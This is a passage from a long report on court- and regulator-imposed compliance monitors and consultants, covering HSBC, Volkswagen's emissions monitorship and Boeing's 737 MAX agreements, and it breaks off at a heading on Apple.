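In November 2013 the OCC's *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013) set written standards for when the agency will require a consultant and how it will review the firm's qualifications, contract and work plan. The title of the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks’ Use* (2017) indicates that auditors judged the agency had set standards and was overseeing the consultants. The standards tightened the supervision of Reed's arrangement but did not replace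 it. The bank still hires the consultant, and OCC (2013) made the bank responsible for checking that the firm is independent enough.

### HSBC's monitor

In December 2012 HSBC, the British bank, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department. The case concerned sanctions and money laundering (Shearman & Sterling, *Second Circuit Finds That HSBC Monitor’s Reports Need Not Be Publicly Disclosed*, 2017). Prosecutors said that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC accepted responsibility, paid about $1.9 billion and agreed to pay for a monitor. The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, head of the compliance firm Exiger (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*).

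HSBC's American arm had already increased its full-time anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 by May 2012, according to the agreement. If too few staff had been the main problem, the monitor should have found a bank well on its way to recovery.

Although HSBC had increased its compliance staff almost tenfold, Cherkasky, the monitor, found that it was moving too slowly. He also found that its compliance technology was inadequate and that senior managers in its American investment bank had resisted unfavourable reports from the bank's own auditors. Prosecutors gave the court a summary of these findings in April 2015. In February 2016 HSBC told its shareholders that Cherkasky had significant concerns about the pace of the work and had come across instances of potential financial crime. He had also declined, for the time being, to certify that the bank was carrying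 out the measures it had promised.

### The ruling that kept the report secret

Most of what outsiders know about Cherkasky's findings comes from short summaries by HSBC and the prosecutors. In 2015 the court received one of his full reports, about 1,000 pages long, under seal. Hubert Dean Moore, a mortgage customer from Pennsylvania who wanted to know whether HSBC still had problems, asked the court to release it. Moore argued that the report was a judicial document, which the public generally has a right to see, according to Quimbee's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A. and HSBC Holdings PLC*.

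In early 2016 Judge John Gleeson agreed. He had claimed the power to supervise the agreement when he approved it, and had remarked that a judge was not "a potted plant". HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. In July 2017 the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017) reversed his orders.

The appeal court reasoned that a document counts as judicial only if it is relevant to something the judge has to decide. Gleeson had no decision to make about HSBC's progress, because enforcing the law is a job for prosecutors. According to the summary in Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), he had intruded on the executive branch's constitutional role by supervising the agreement unprompted. *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*, a commentary from the University of Virginia School of Law, objected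 that the ruling left judges with almost nothing to do.

There is a decent argument for secrecy in a case like this one, because a full account of the gaps in a bank's defences would be useful to money launderers. But the ruling depends on the judge's role, not on what the report contains, so it also applies to reports that would carry no such risk. A monitor's report under a deferred prosecution agreement will now usually stay private unless the prosecutors or the company choose to release it.

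### The end of the agreement and the FinCEN Files

The agreement expired on schedule in December 2017, and prosecutors had the charges dismissed. Cherkasky stayed on for a time to report to British and American bank regulators, so the authorities evidently did not consider the work finished.

In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files. The investigation drew on more than 2,100 leaked reports of suspicious transactions that banks had filed with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. Some of the reports involved HSBC during the monitorship. In October 2013 the bank reported payments connected to WCM777, an investment scheme it suspected was a fraud, but it kept moving millions of dollars for the scheme into early 2014. American authorities later estimated the fraud at about $80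 million.

HSBC replied that the information was historical and predated the end of the agreement. It said it had overhauled its defences against financial crime since 2012 and become a much safer institution, and pointed out that the Justice Department had accepted in 2017 that it had met its obligations. It also said it had always met its legal duty to report suspicious activity.

The reply is partly fair. Banks file these reports on suspicion, not proof, and the leaked ones were a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of the total. The WCM777 reports even suggest that HSBC's staff could spot a fraud. The failure came at the next step, when somebody with authority had to stop the money. The leak can't show whether HSBC handled such cases better by 2017 than in 2013. Cherkasky's reports might, but they remain secret.

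### Reports softened for a client

The consultants finished too little of the foreclosure review to show whether bank-paid reviewers go easy on their clients. New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, found more direct evidence when it investigated consultants' work for other banks. Deloitte, PwC and Promontory, the three firms that had defended their independence to the Senate subcommittee in April 2013, all settled with the department within about two and a half years.

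Deloitte was the first consultant to settle with New York's Department of Financial Services, in June 2013. It had reviewed money-laundering controls at Standard Chartered, a British bank that regulators later penalised for hiding transactions with Iran. At the bank's request, Deloitte removed from its final report a recommendation about a type of payment message that could conceal who was sending money. It also gave Standard Chartered confidential information about other banks. Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed to take no new consulting work for a year at banks the department regulated. The department did not find that Deloitte had deliberately helped the bank launder money.

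PwC paid $25 million in 2014 for softening a report on a Japanese bank under pressure from the bank. In August 2015, in another case involving Standard Chartered, the department accused Promontory of lacking independent judgement and toning down its reports on the bank's sanctions violations. Promontory at first rejected the accusation and said it would fight. Two weeks later it settled for $15 million, agreed not to take on new work that needed the department's approval for six months, and acknowledged that some of its conduct had fallen short of the department's current requirements.

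In each case the firm wrote a report with real findings, then changed the parts its client disliked. A regulator who sees only the final version is unlikely to notice the changes. The three settlements don't show how common this is, because they involve only firms that were caught. But in an experiment in India, pollution auditors also reported more accurately when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. Regulators could partly address the problem by reading the drafts and talking to the reviewer without the bank present.

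### TD Bank under two monitors

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, is an example of current practice. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law that requires banks to guard against money laundering. The group agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and one of them had bribed employees with gift cards. Prosecutors traced much of the failure to a budget rule under which executives expected spending to stay flat each year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew. The compliance department had put off improvements it knew it needed.

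TD's settlement imposed two monitorships, one for three years under the plea agreement with the Justice Department and one for four years under an order from FinCEN. The government now screens monitor candidates for conflicts of interest much more closely than the OCC did in 2011, but the company under review still pays the monitors, and their reports are still confidential.

TD has more to lose by stalling than HSBC did. It has a criminal conviction and five years of probation, whereas HSBC had a charge that prosecutors would drop. The OCC also capped the total assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion, much as the Fed had capped Wells Fargo's, and can make the banks cut those assets by up to 7 percent if they miss their deadlines.

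When TD settled, it said it had already brought in more than 700 anti-money-laundering specialists. In 2025 it told shareholders that it expected to complete most of its repairs by the end of the year and spend 2026 and 2027 testing whether they worked. It budgeted about $500 million for the programme in 2025 and a similar amount for 2026. On their original terms, both monitorships run into late 2027 or beyond.

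## Volkswagen's monitor after the emissions fraud

Volkswagen, like TD Bank, pleaded guilty to federal crimes and accepted a monitor as part of its plea deal. Its misconduct was in engineering, and the monitor had to publish some of his findings.

### How the software cheated

American regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, using driving patterns they had published in advance. Volkswagen's engine software could recognise those patterns, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose facts the company accepted as true. During a test, the software ran the emissions controls properly and the car met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, it cut the controls back, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. In 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road.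 They added a check on the steering wheel, which doesn't turn during a dynamometer test. In larger engines, the software used less of the fluid that cleans the exhaust when the car was on the road. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States had one of these two kinds of software.

Volkswagen already had engineers who knew the emissions cheating was wrong. Some objected in 2006, and the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. Others raised concerns about the steering check before a more senior manager approved it in 2013. In 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions on the road at up to about 40 times the limit, and the company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. Around 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands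 of documents. More engineers would have made little difference unless someone outside engine development had the power to stop a car from going on sale.

### One man in two jobs

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. The fine calculated under sentencing rules was at least $17 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20 percent for cooperation and another $11 billion for civil settlements the company was already paying, and agreed to a fine of $2.8 billion and three years' probation. At the sentencing in April, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had chosen Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, as monitor.

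A civil settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), added a $1.45 billion penalty and required an independent compliance auditor. The plea agreement required the same person to serve as both monitor and auditor. In *Chapter 1* of a case study of the monitorship, McDevitt (2021) ranks the monitorship among the largest in history and the double role among the most unusual.

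| | Monitor under the plea agreement | Auditor under the civil decree |
|---|---|---|
| What Thompson checked | The compliance and ethics programme | Whether Volkswagen did what the decree listed |
| Who read the reports | Prosecutors and the company | The Justice Department, the company and the public, except for confidential details |
| When he reported | March 2018, February 2019, November 2019 | August 2018, September 2019, June 2020 |
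| How the job ended | He certified the programme | His last audit found no new violations |

For each job, Volkswagen had to nominate three candidates, and the Justice Department could reject them all. The company paid Thompson and could not employ him for two years afterwards. Under the decree, he and Volkswagen agreed his pay between themselves, though the department could ask to see the contract. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship* names five leaders of his team, three of them former federal prosecutors. An environmental lawyer who had also monitored the power company Duke Energy led the emissions work. Specialists in emissions, auditing and risk worked with the leaders. The monitorship did not cover Porsche, another Volkswagen subsidiary.

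Like most monitors, Thompson could recommend changes but not impose them. Volkswagen had 150 days to adopt the recommendations in his first report. It could object within 60 days that one was impractical or too expensive, but then had to propose an alternative. If they still disagreed, Volkswagen could hold off on adopting the recommendation while prosecutors considered the dispute. If Thompson believed that the company had installed a new defeat device (the legal term for cheating software) or lied to an American authority, he had to tell prosecutors immediately. He was not supposed to investigate the original fraud, a restriction also found in two of the agreements that Ford and Hess read. If the company broke the agreement, prosecutors could extend the monitorship by up to a year or bring new charges.

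The decree also helped prevent softened reports. Thompson had to send each draft audit to the Justice Department and Volkswagen at the same time, so officials could see what he changed after the company commented. New York's bank regulator could not see changes to Deloitte's drafts on Standard Chartered in this way. For the confidential reports, however, the plea agreement let Thompson show Volkswagen a draft without having to send it to prosecutors.

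### Documents withheld from the monitor

Thompson published his first audit in August 2018. He disagreed with some of Volkswagen's decisions to withhold information on grounds of privacy rights or attorney-client privilege, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018). The company promised to provide information more readily and to discuss the problem with him more often. Thompson had identified 176 corrective actions in 2017 and another 240 in 2018, but the audit didn't describe them. Volkswagen announced in 2020 that his third audit had found no "new" violations of the decree, which suggests that he had found some in an earlier one.

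Volkswagen had a motive for claiming privilege, because anything it gave Thompson might later reach people who were suing or prosecuting it. At the time of the first audit, prosecutors in Braunschweig, Germany, had identified 39 suspects in the emissions case. They were also investigating whether Volkswagen's chairman and chief executive had told investors about the financial damage soon enough.

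The privacy dispute reflects a problem for any monitor who works across borders. The plea agreement made Thompson's access subject to data protection and labour laws, which in Germany restrict what an employer can hand over about its staff. If Volkswagen withheld something on those grounds, it had to try to satisfy Thompson within the law. If that failed, he could make the company send prosecutors a written notice that described the material in general terms and gave the legal reason for withholding it. Prosecutors could then ask again, but the agreement didn't provide for anyone independent to decide whether German law forbade disclosure.

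The civil decree was ambiguous on the same point. Its preamble stated that other countries' laws would not affect Volkswagen's obligations, but its access clause allowed the company to seek to withhold material if it reasonably believed disclosure would be inconsistent with "applicable law".

A company can sincerely object on privacy grounds, since it may face penalties at home if it breaks German law to satisfy an American monitor. But a company can also use the objection to hide wrongdoing, and Volkswagen's employees had recently destroyed evidence. The two sides could have reduced the problem by agreeing in advance to have an independent German lawyer review disputed files and remove names where necessary.

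### What Volkswagen changed

The decree's most important engineering reform was to take emissions testing away from the people who developed the cars. A separate certification group had to control the tests and the test vehicles. Volkswagen also had to follow its "Golden Rules" handbook, which set procedures for developing and testing engine software and for taking problems to a product safety committee.

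For three model years, the company also had to test cars on public roads with portable equipment. The tests covered a third of its American test groups, the sets of similar vehicles that regulators certify together. An independent tester had to check cars from two groups each year, using its own methods. Volkswagen had to publish the results and could not claim they were confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Other Documents and Reports* page lists the reports for 2017 and 2018.

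These road tests were the closest the settlement came to checking Volkswagen's conduct directly, and they resembled the tests that had exposed the fraud. But a single car represented each test group, and the decree acknowledged that American law had no pass-fail standard for road tests.

Volkswagen had to employ trained staff to run its whistleblower system, treat breaches of American environmental law as serious violations, and report to the Justice Department on all such alerts. An engineer in the position of those who objected in 2006 could now report concerns without going through the head of engine development, though it is harder to know whether the engineer would trust the system.

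Discipline was limited at first. By the time of the plea, Volkswagen had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more. Investigators had identified more than 40 people involved, including some at the supplier Bosch, according to Fortune (2018). Volkswagen's annual employee reviews, which affected performance pay, also covered compliance with its code of conduct.

Volkswagen counted nearly 300 new or revised internal rules and policies during the monitorship. That figure measures activity, and a company that complied only on paper could produce a similar one.

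### What Thompson certified

In November 2018 Thompson said his team and the company would begin testing whether the new procedures worked. Lincoln Daily News' *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal* quotes him as saying he would have to certify that the programme was "effective". The plea agreement set a slightly lower standard, under which he had to certify whether the programme was "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations" of anti-fraud and environmental laws.

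In October 2019 the Justice Department and Thompson gave Volkswagen another 90 days to test its measures and adjust them where necessary, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. The monitorship ended in September 2020 with Thompson's certification.

Thompson certified a compliance programme, which includes things like rules, staff, training and reporting lines. A company can have a well-designed programme and still commit fraud if senior managers bypass it. To certify conduct, a monitor would have to establish that the cars met emissions limits on the road and that the company had told regulators the truth. Thompson had some evidence of that kind from his audits, and his team was supposed to test the programme in practice. But even a very thorough monitor can't certify how managers will behave after the monitor leaves.

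Thompson called Volkswagen a better company than it had been three years earlier, but said that lasting success would need "continued vigilance". The public can't check his reasons, because the three reports behind the certificate are confidential. The announcements of success came from Volkswagen and from the law firm of one of Thompson's deputies, both of which had a stake in the outcome.

### After the monitorship

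Volkswagen continued the work at first. Its *Holistic integrity and compliance management system*, part of the 2020 annual report, describes a new management board committee on integrity and compliance, and measures based on Thompson's recommendations that were still under way. Outside supervision also continued, under a second auditor that the company had accepted in a 2019 settlement with the EPA. The auditor was due to serve three years, and the settlement kept Volkswagen eligible for American government contracts.

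In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €500 million for colluding with BMW and Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhaust. The collusion ended in 2014, before the monitorship began, so it is not evidence that the monitorship failed.

In July 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that the update Volkswagen had installed to replace the original cheating software in its European diesels also contained a defeat device. The update weakened one of the emissions controls when the air was colder than 15°C or hotter than 33°C. Volkswagen argued that this protected the engine, and the German regulator had approved the update. Volkswagen had developed it before Thompson arrived, and the American decree disclaimed any attempt to enforce other countries' emissions laws. Still, cars were running on that software throughout his term, so a certificate issued under American settlements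 was a poor guide to whether Volkswagen's cars were legal in Europe.

### What would have happened without a monitor

Volkswagen would probably have stopped this kind of cheating even without a monitor. By early 2018, American authorities had taken $25 billion from it in fines, penalties and restitution, including the cost of buying cars back. That was about $43,000 per car, more than many of the cars had cost new. The total bill had passed $33 billion by the end of the monitorship (Associated Press, 2020). Individuals were at risk too, since the Justice Department had charged seven current and former executives by April 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

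Volkswagen also had much less reason to cheat than before. Its engineers had written the cheating software because they couldn't design a diesel that met the American limits and attracted enough buyers, and after the scandal the company stopped selling diesel cars in the United States. Its petrol cars still had to pass emissions tests, but cheating had become riskier. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) found that the agency had since added effective controls to detect cars that broke the rules.

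Many of the reforms also predate Thompson. Volkswagen wrote the first version of the Golden Rules in January 2016, started an integrity campaign that June and approved the new whistleblower system in September. It also created a management board post for legal affairs and compliance before signing the plea agreement. For these measures, the decree mainly made existing plans binding.

The best evidence that Thompson added something is that he still found hundreds of corrective actions for Volkswagen to take after it had designed those reforms, though without details it is impossible to tell how many mattered. The extension in 2019 also suggests that he and prosecutors would not accept untested procedures just because time was running out. He seems to have had some influence on senior management too. Volkswagen reported that Herbert Diess, who became chief executive in 2018, publicly endorsed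 Thompson's demand that integrity matter as much as developing, building or selling cars. Large penalties give managers a reason to avoid another scandal, but someone still has to check that the new approval process works, and an outsider may do that better than the managers who designed it.

Porsche could provide a rough comparison. It belonged to the same group and had sold diesels with Audi's rigged engines. The civil decree also required it to separate testing from development and publish road tests, but Porsche had no monitor. If Volkswagen and Audi had clearly done better than Porsche in emissions tests since 2017, that would be some evidence that Thompson made a difference.

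## Boeing's agreement without a monitor and what followed

Boeing, like Porsche, settled without a monitor. Its case is a better test of that approach because prosecutors later concluded that the company had not kept its promises.

### The crashes and the 2021 agreement

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS had activated, automatically pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre and later extended it to nearly the whole speed range.

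Boeing admitted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in January 2021, that two of its technical pilots had hidden this change from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need. The group approved a few hours of computer study instead of flight simulator sessions, and the pilots' manuals left out MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million of that, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved through the fraud.

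Prosecutors gave four main reasons for not requiring a monitor:

- few employees had taken part, and senior managers had not helped them;
- other employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change to MCAS;
- Boeing had already improved its compliance programme;
- Boeing had agreed to report on its own progress.

The first two reasons are fair points about the original fraud. But Boeing was promising to prevent fraud throughout its operations, and a conspiracy between two pilots is poor evidence about whether a factory keeps honest records. The fourth reason rests on the assumption that self-reporting would work. Prosecutors also noted Boeing's 1989 conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement and a 2015 safety settlement with the FAA, which together made a reasonable case for appointing an independent monitor.

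### What Boeing had to build

Before it signed the agreement, Boeing had appointed its first global chief compliance officer (in May 2020), created a board safety committee, and made its engineers report through the chief engineer instead of the business units.

The agreement required an anti-fraud programme with written policies, yearly reviews, training, a confidential reporting channel and regular testing. The executive in charge had to have direct access to the board and "sufficient resources and authority". Like the Fed's order at Wells Fargo, the agreement did not specify how many staff or how much money that meant.

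Boeing then had to check its own work. It wrote a plan for each review, and prosecutors could comment on the plan and had the final say. Boeing had to deliver a first report within a year and at least two more before the agreement expired. It also had to meet prosecutors every quarter. The reports were confidential. Prosecutors could question Boeing, but they relied largely on its account of what was happening in its factories.

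The victims' families asked the court to add a monitor. Boeing's side answered that the system was working and that a monitor would be "duplicative", as quoted by JD Supra. A federal judge in Texas denied the families' request in February 2023, Compliance Week reported. In December 2023, an appeal court agreed that a judge could not rewrite the agreement.

### The door panel and the finding of breach

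On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

The 2021 agreement expired two days after the accident. Prosecutors then had six months to decide whether Boeing had complied, as the Justice Department (2024) told the families in a letter. On 14 May, prosecutors declared a breach. The families' lawyers argued that the accident had forced the department to act, but the formal finding was about Boeing's compliance programme.

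The findings appear in an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). They are the prosecutors' views, and Boeing did not have to accept them as true. Prosecutors credited Boeing with "considerable steps", including new rules and training on communicating with regulators. But they found that Boeing had not sufficiently extended its anti-fraud work to manufacturing and quality, and they described three problems.

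The first was work done out of sequence. Boeing's instructions set the order in which workers assemble an aircraft, and doing a missed step later is harder and more likely to introduce defects. In risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing recognised that out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives still prioritised moving aircraft through the factory over reducing such work. The compliance department took no part in the assessments.

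Boeing also had problems with removal records. Workers who take out an installed part must create a record, which triggers checks that someone has put the part back properly. During the agreement, Boeing received numerous reports that workers were not following this rule, and the FAA had taken numerous actions over it since 2019. The required record was missing for the Alaska Airlines panel.

Prosecutors also found false "stamps", the marks mechanics and inspectors use to confirm that they have finished a job correctly. Boeing relies on these stamps when it certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is fit to fly. Boeing received hundreds of reports of stamping violations and responded with training and reminders, but did not test well enough whether these worked. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamping at its 787 factory in South Carolina, where the employees involved did not understand the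 policy. Boeing's settlement with the FAA (2015) had already covered the accuracy of stamping.

Boeing therefore had much of what an inspector could easily count, including a chief compliance officer, a department, policies and courses. But the department concentrated on what Boeing told regulators and had too little influence over the factory records behind those statements. A monitor might have noticed this earlier, but only by spending time in the factories and knowing what to look for.

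### The 2024 plea deal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original fraud charge. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) set out the terms: another $243.6 million in fines, three years' probation, a monitor, and a minimum budget for compliance, quality and safety. The deal gave Boeing no immunity over the lost panel, as Koenig and Durkin Richer (2024) reported in *Boeing will admit fraud charge to avoid criminal trial over 737 Max*.

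The minimum budget was $455 million over the probation term, or about $152 million a year. Prosecutors said this was roughly 75 percent more than Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance programme in 2024, which implies a planned budget of about $87 million. The comparison overstates the increase because Boeing could count spending on quality and safety toward the minimum, while the planned figure covered only compliance. An aircraft maker already spends a lot on quality, so Boeing might have met much of the requirement with work it would have done anyway.

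Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement* argued that the main risk at Boeing was pressure from managers to hit production and financial targets, and that the agreement did not make clear how the company would deal with it. More compliance spending would not help much if supervisors still rewarded speed.

Prosecutors changed their usual way of choosing a monitor after the families complained. Instead of letting Boeing nominate candidates, the Justice Department would advertise the job and shortlist six people. Boeing could strike out one, and the judge would have ten days to raise concerns about the final choice. The families remained worried about Boeing's influence, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*. They wanted the court to choose the monitor and to require Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as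 a condition of probation.

The monitor would have been an expert in fraud and compliance, with no authority to review Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *The DOJ mandates on Boeing look to designed for FRAUD not SAFETY* asked how a fraud expert could tell whether the technical data Boeing gave the FAA was wrong. In a brief that August, the Justice Department (2024) answered that a monitor with power over safety could give Boeing instructions that conflicted with the FAA's. The department also argued that an anti-fraud monitor would help the FAA by making sure Boeing gave the agency accurate information.

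That division of labour is sensible if the two overseers work closely together. But Boeing's fraud risk was in its build records, and someone who can't judge how an aircraft was built will struggle to spot false records. The monitor would at least have needed engineers on the team.

### Why the judge rejected it

On 5 December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected Boeing's plea agreement. The court's *Order* (2024) gives two grounds, both about the monitor.

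One was a clause requiring prosecutors to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". The government insisted that it would choose on merit and that diversity included professional background, such as never having worked for the department. O'Connor was not convinced, because the government had described its use of "diversity" as generally consistent with a 2021 executive order whose definition of the term included race. He concluded that the clause required prosecutors to consider race, and worried that Boeing might do the same when it struck out a candidate.

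O'Connor also objected that the deal sidelined the court. The monitor would answer to prosecutors, and Boeing could reject the monitor's recommendations without violating its probation. Prosecutors pointed out that their Fraud Section had overseen more than 60 monitors in two decades. O'Connor replied that they had already spent three years overseeing Boeing and that, if Boeing really had breached the agreement, "the Government's attempt to ensure compliance has failed". He thought the public interest now required the court to step in.

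This second objection mattered more for safety, but rejecting the deal did not produce a stronger monitor. A judge can refuse a plea agreement of this kind but can't write a new one. The prosecutors could go to trial, negotiate another plea or drop the charge. A conviction at trial would have let O'Connor set the terms of probation himself, but an acquittal would have left Boeing with no monitor and the families with no restitution from the criminal case.

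### A consultant instead of a monitor

On 29 May 2025 the department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing would not plead guilty, and it would hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. It would pay the same $243.6 million penalty, put another $444.5 million into a fund for the families and keep the $455 million spending commitment, counted from July 2024. At least twice a year, Boeing has to show prosecutors how much it has spent toward that commitment. The cost of carrying out the consultant's recommendations counts toward the total, but the consultant's fees do not.

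| | Monitor in the rejected 2024 plea | Consultant in the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Prosecutors, from six candidates, after Boeing strikes one | Boeing proposes one, and prosecutors approve or refuse |
| Term | Three years | Two years |
| Main job | Evaluate the compliance programme, including the commitment of the board and senior managers | Help Boeing assess its programme and observe Boeing's own tests |
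| Work plan | The monitor writes it; Boeing and prosecutors comment | Boeing and the consultant write it together; prosecutors comment |
| Access | A right to documents, facilities and employees, with exceptions such as legal privilege | No general right of access, but the consultant must tell prosecutors if Boeing withholds necessary information without good cause |
| Recommendations | Rejecting them would not violate probation | Boeing decides, and must give prosecutors its reasons for any refusal |
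| Reports | At least three, with a public summary each year | At least two, all confidential |
| Engineering and manufacturing decisions | No review | No review |

Boeing pays in both cases. The consultant can't work for Boeing for two years after the agreement ends. Prosecutors can reject a candidate only for lacking expertise, having a conflict of interest or not accepting that restriction. The consultant must report apparent crimes directly to prosecutors, but will usually raise less certain suspicions of lawbreaking with Boeing first.

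The consultant is therefore close to the Advisor on Ford and Hess's scale. The monitor would have been more independent and would have given the public some information each year, though much less than Volkswagen's published audits did. Otherwise the two roles differed less than their titles suggest, because neither overseer could make Boeing adopt a recommendation and neither could question how it built an aircraft.

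Prosecutors justified the lighter terms by citing Boeing's "meaningful improvements" and the FAA's promise of continued close supervision. Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify at the end that the programme meets the agreement's requirements, and they risk prosecution if they lie. Prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing has broken the agreement, and if they find that it has, they can extend the agreement by up to a year or bring the fraud charge again.

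### The dismissal and the families' appeal

Because prosecutors had charged Boeing in 2021, they had to ask O'Connor to dismiss the charge. He had little leverage because, even if he refused, the agreement would still bar the department from prosecuting Boeing for the original fraud as long as the company complied.

O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025. He said he did not think it served the public interest, and he criticised the idea that Boeing would reform with a consultant it chose itself. But he found that he lacked the authority to stop the dismissal.

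Some of the families appealed a week later. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* summarises the outcome. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, ruled that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The court also found that prosecutors had not broken the victims' rights law by failing to consult the families or misleading them about the new deal. That law did not let the court review whether dismissing the case was a good decision. The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June.

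O'Connor had rejected a deal that included a monitor because it gave the court too small a role. The case ended with neither a monitor nor any role for the court. The families had asked for stronger oversight of Boeing for more than three years, but no court had been able to order it.

### What the FAA found in the factories

The FAA did much more than prosecutors to examine how Boeing built aircraft. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it spent six weeks auditing Boeing's 737 production and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the fuselages. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and Spirit failed 7 of 13. The failures show that the problems went well beyond one missing set of bolts, though they don't measure the share of aircraft that were defective, because each audit examined one part of the production process.

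The FAA's own supervision had been weak. Its head told senators in June 2024 that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspecting the work. The agency was putting more inspectors in the factories, with a target of 55 at Boeing and Spirit. That October, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were still ineffective. Some proposals would station government evaluators inside AI developers, much as the FAA places inspectors in factories.

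Fines were a minor threat to a company of Boeing's size. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) covered three earlier cases, one of which the agency had offered to settle for about $3.9 million. In September 2025 the FAA proposed another $3.1 million in fines for hundreds of quality violations from around the time of the panel accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

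The FAA's production limit had more force. In January 2024 the agency capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, which tied Boeing's growth to its quality, much as the Fed's asset cap did at Wells Fargo. Boeing also had to report measures such as hours of rework and unfinished work on aircraft leaving the factory.

In October 2025 the FAA raised Boeing's production limit to 42 a month after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. A few weeks earlier it had let Boeing resume issuing some of its own airworthiness certificates, in alternating weeks with FAA staff. Both decisions suggest that quality had improved, and they came from an agency whose inspectors had watched the work, but they are weaker evidence than defect rates, which the FAA did not give when it announced the higher limit. Any improvement probably came mostly from the FAA's inspectors and production limit, and from changes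 Boeing made under that pressure, because the new agreement was only a few months old.

### The 2025 policy on monitors

The Justice Department issued its new policy on monitors on 12 May 2025, 17 days before it signed the agreement with Boeing. The memorandum limits monitors' fees and gives existing regulators preference over monitors. Under it, prosecutors are to require a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. They must consider how likely the crime is to happen again and whether the company's controls are mature enough to test.

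The department also reviewed its existing monitorships. Before the memorandum came out, it had released the commodities company Glencore from two of them more than a year early. Glencore had pleaded guilty in 2022 to bribery and manipulating fuel prices.

The case for the policy is that monitors can be expensive, stray from the original offence and take up staff time the company could spend fixing its problems. Zimmer's monitorship, with its single-line bills, shows the risk. But cost is a weak reason for leaving Boeing without a monitor. At Zimmer's highest reported price, $52 million, a monitor would have cost about a ninth of the $455 million Boeing had to spend anyway. Boeing's monitor might well have cost more, but the new limits on fees and budgets would have helped control the cost.

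The FAA's existing supervision is a weak reason to forgo a monitor at Boeing, because the company's crime was to deceive its regulator, and the FAA still depends on Boeing's records when it decides whether an aircraft is safe. The argument is better in general, since a second overseer can duplicate the first one's work. In August 2024 prosecutors argued that a monitor would help the FAA by making the information it received from Boeing more accurate, but nine months later they cited the FAA's supervision as a reason to accept a consultant instead.

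## Compliance overseers imposed on Apple and ZTE

HSBC, Volkswagen and Boeing each signed an agreement to have an overseer, but Apple was given a monitor after losing a trial and objected from the start. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, signed a settlement with the US government, lied to the government while bound by it, and then had to accept an overseer the government chose. The two cases help show how much an overseer can do at a company that doesn't want one.

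### How Apple got a monitor

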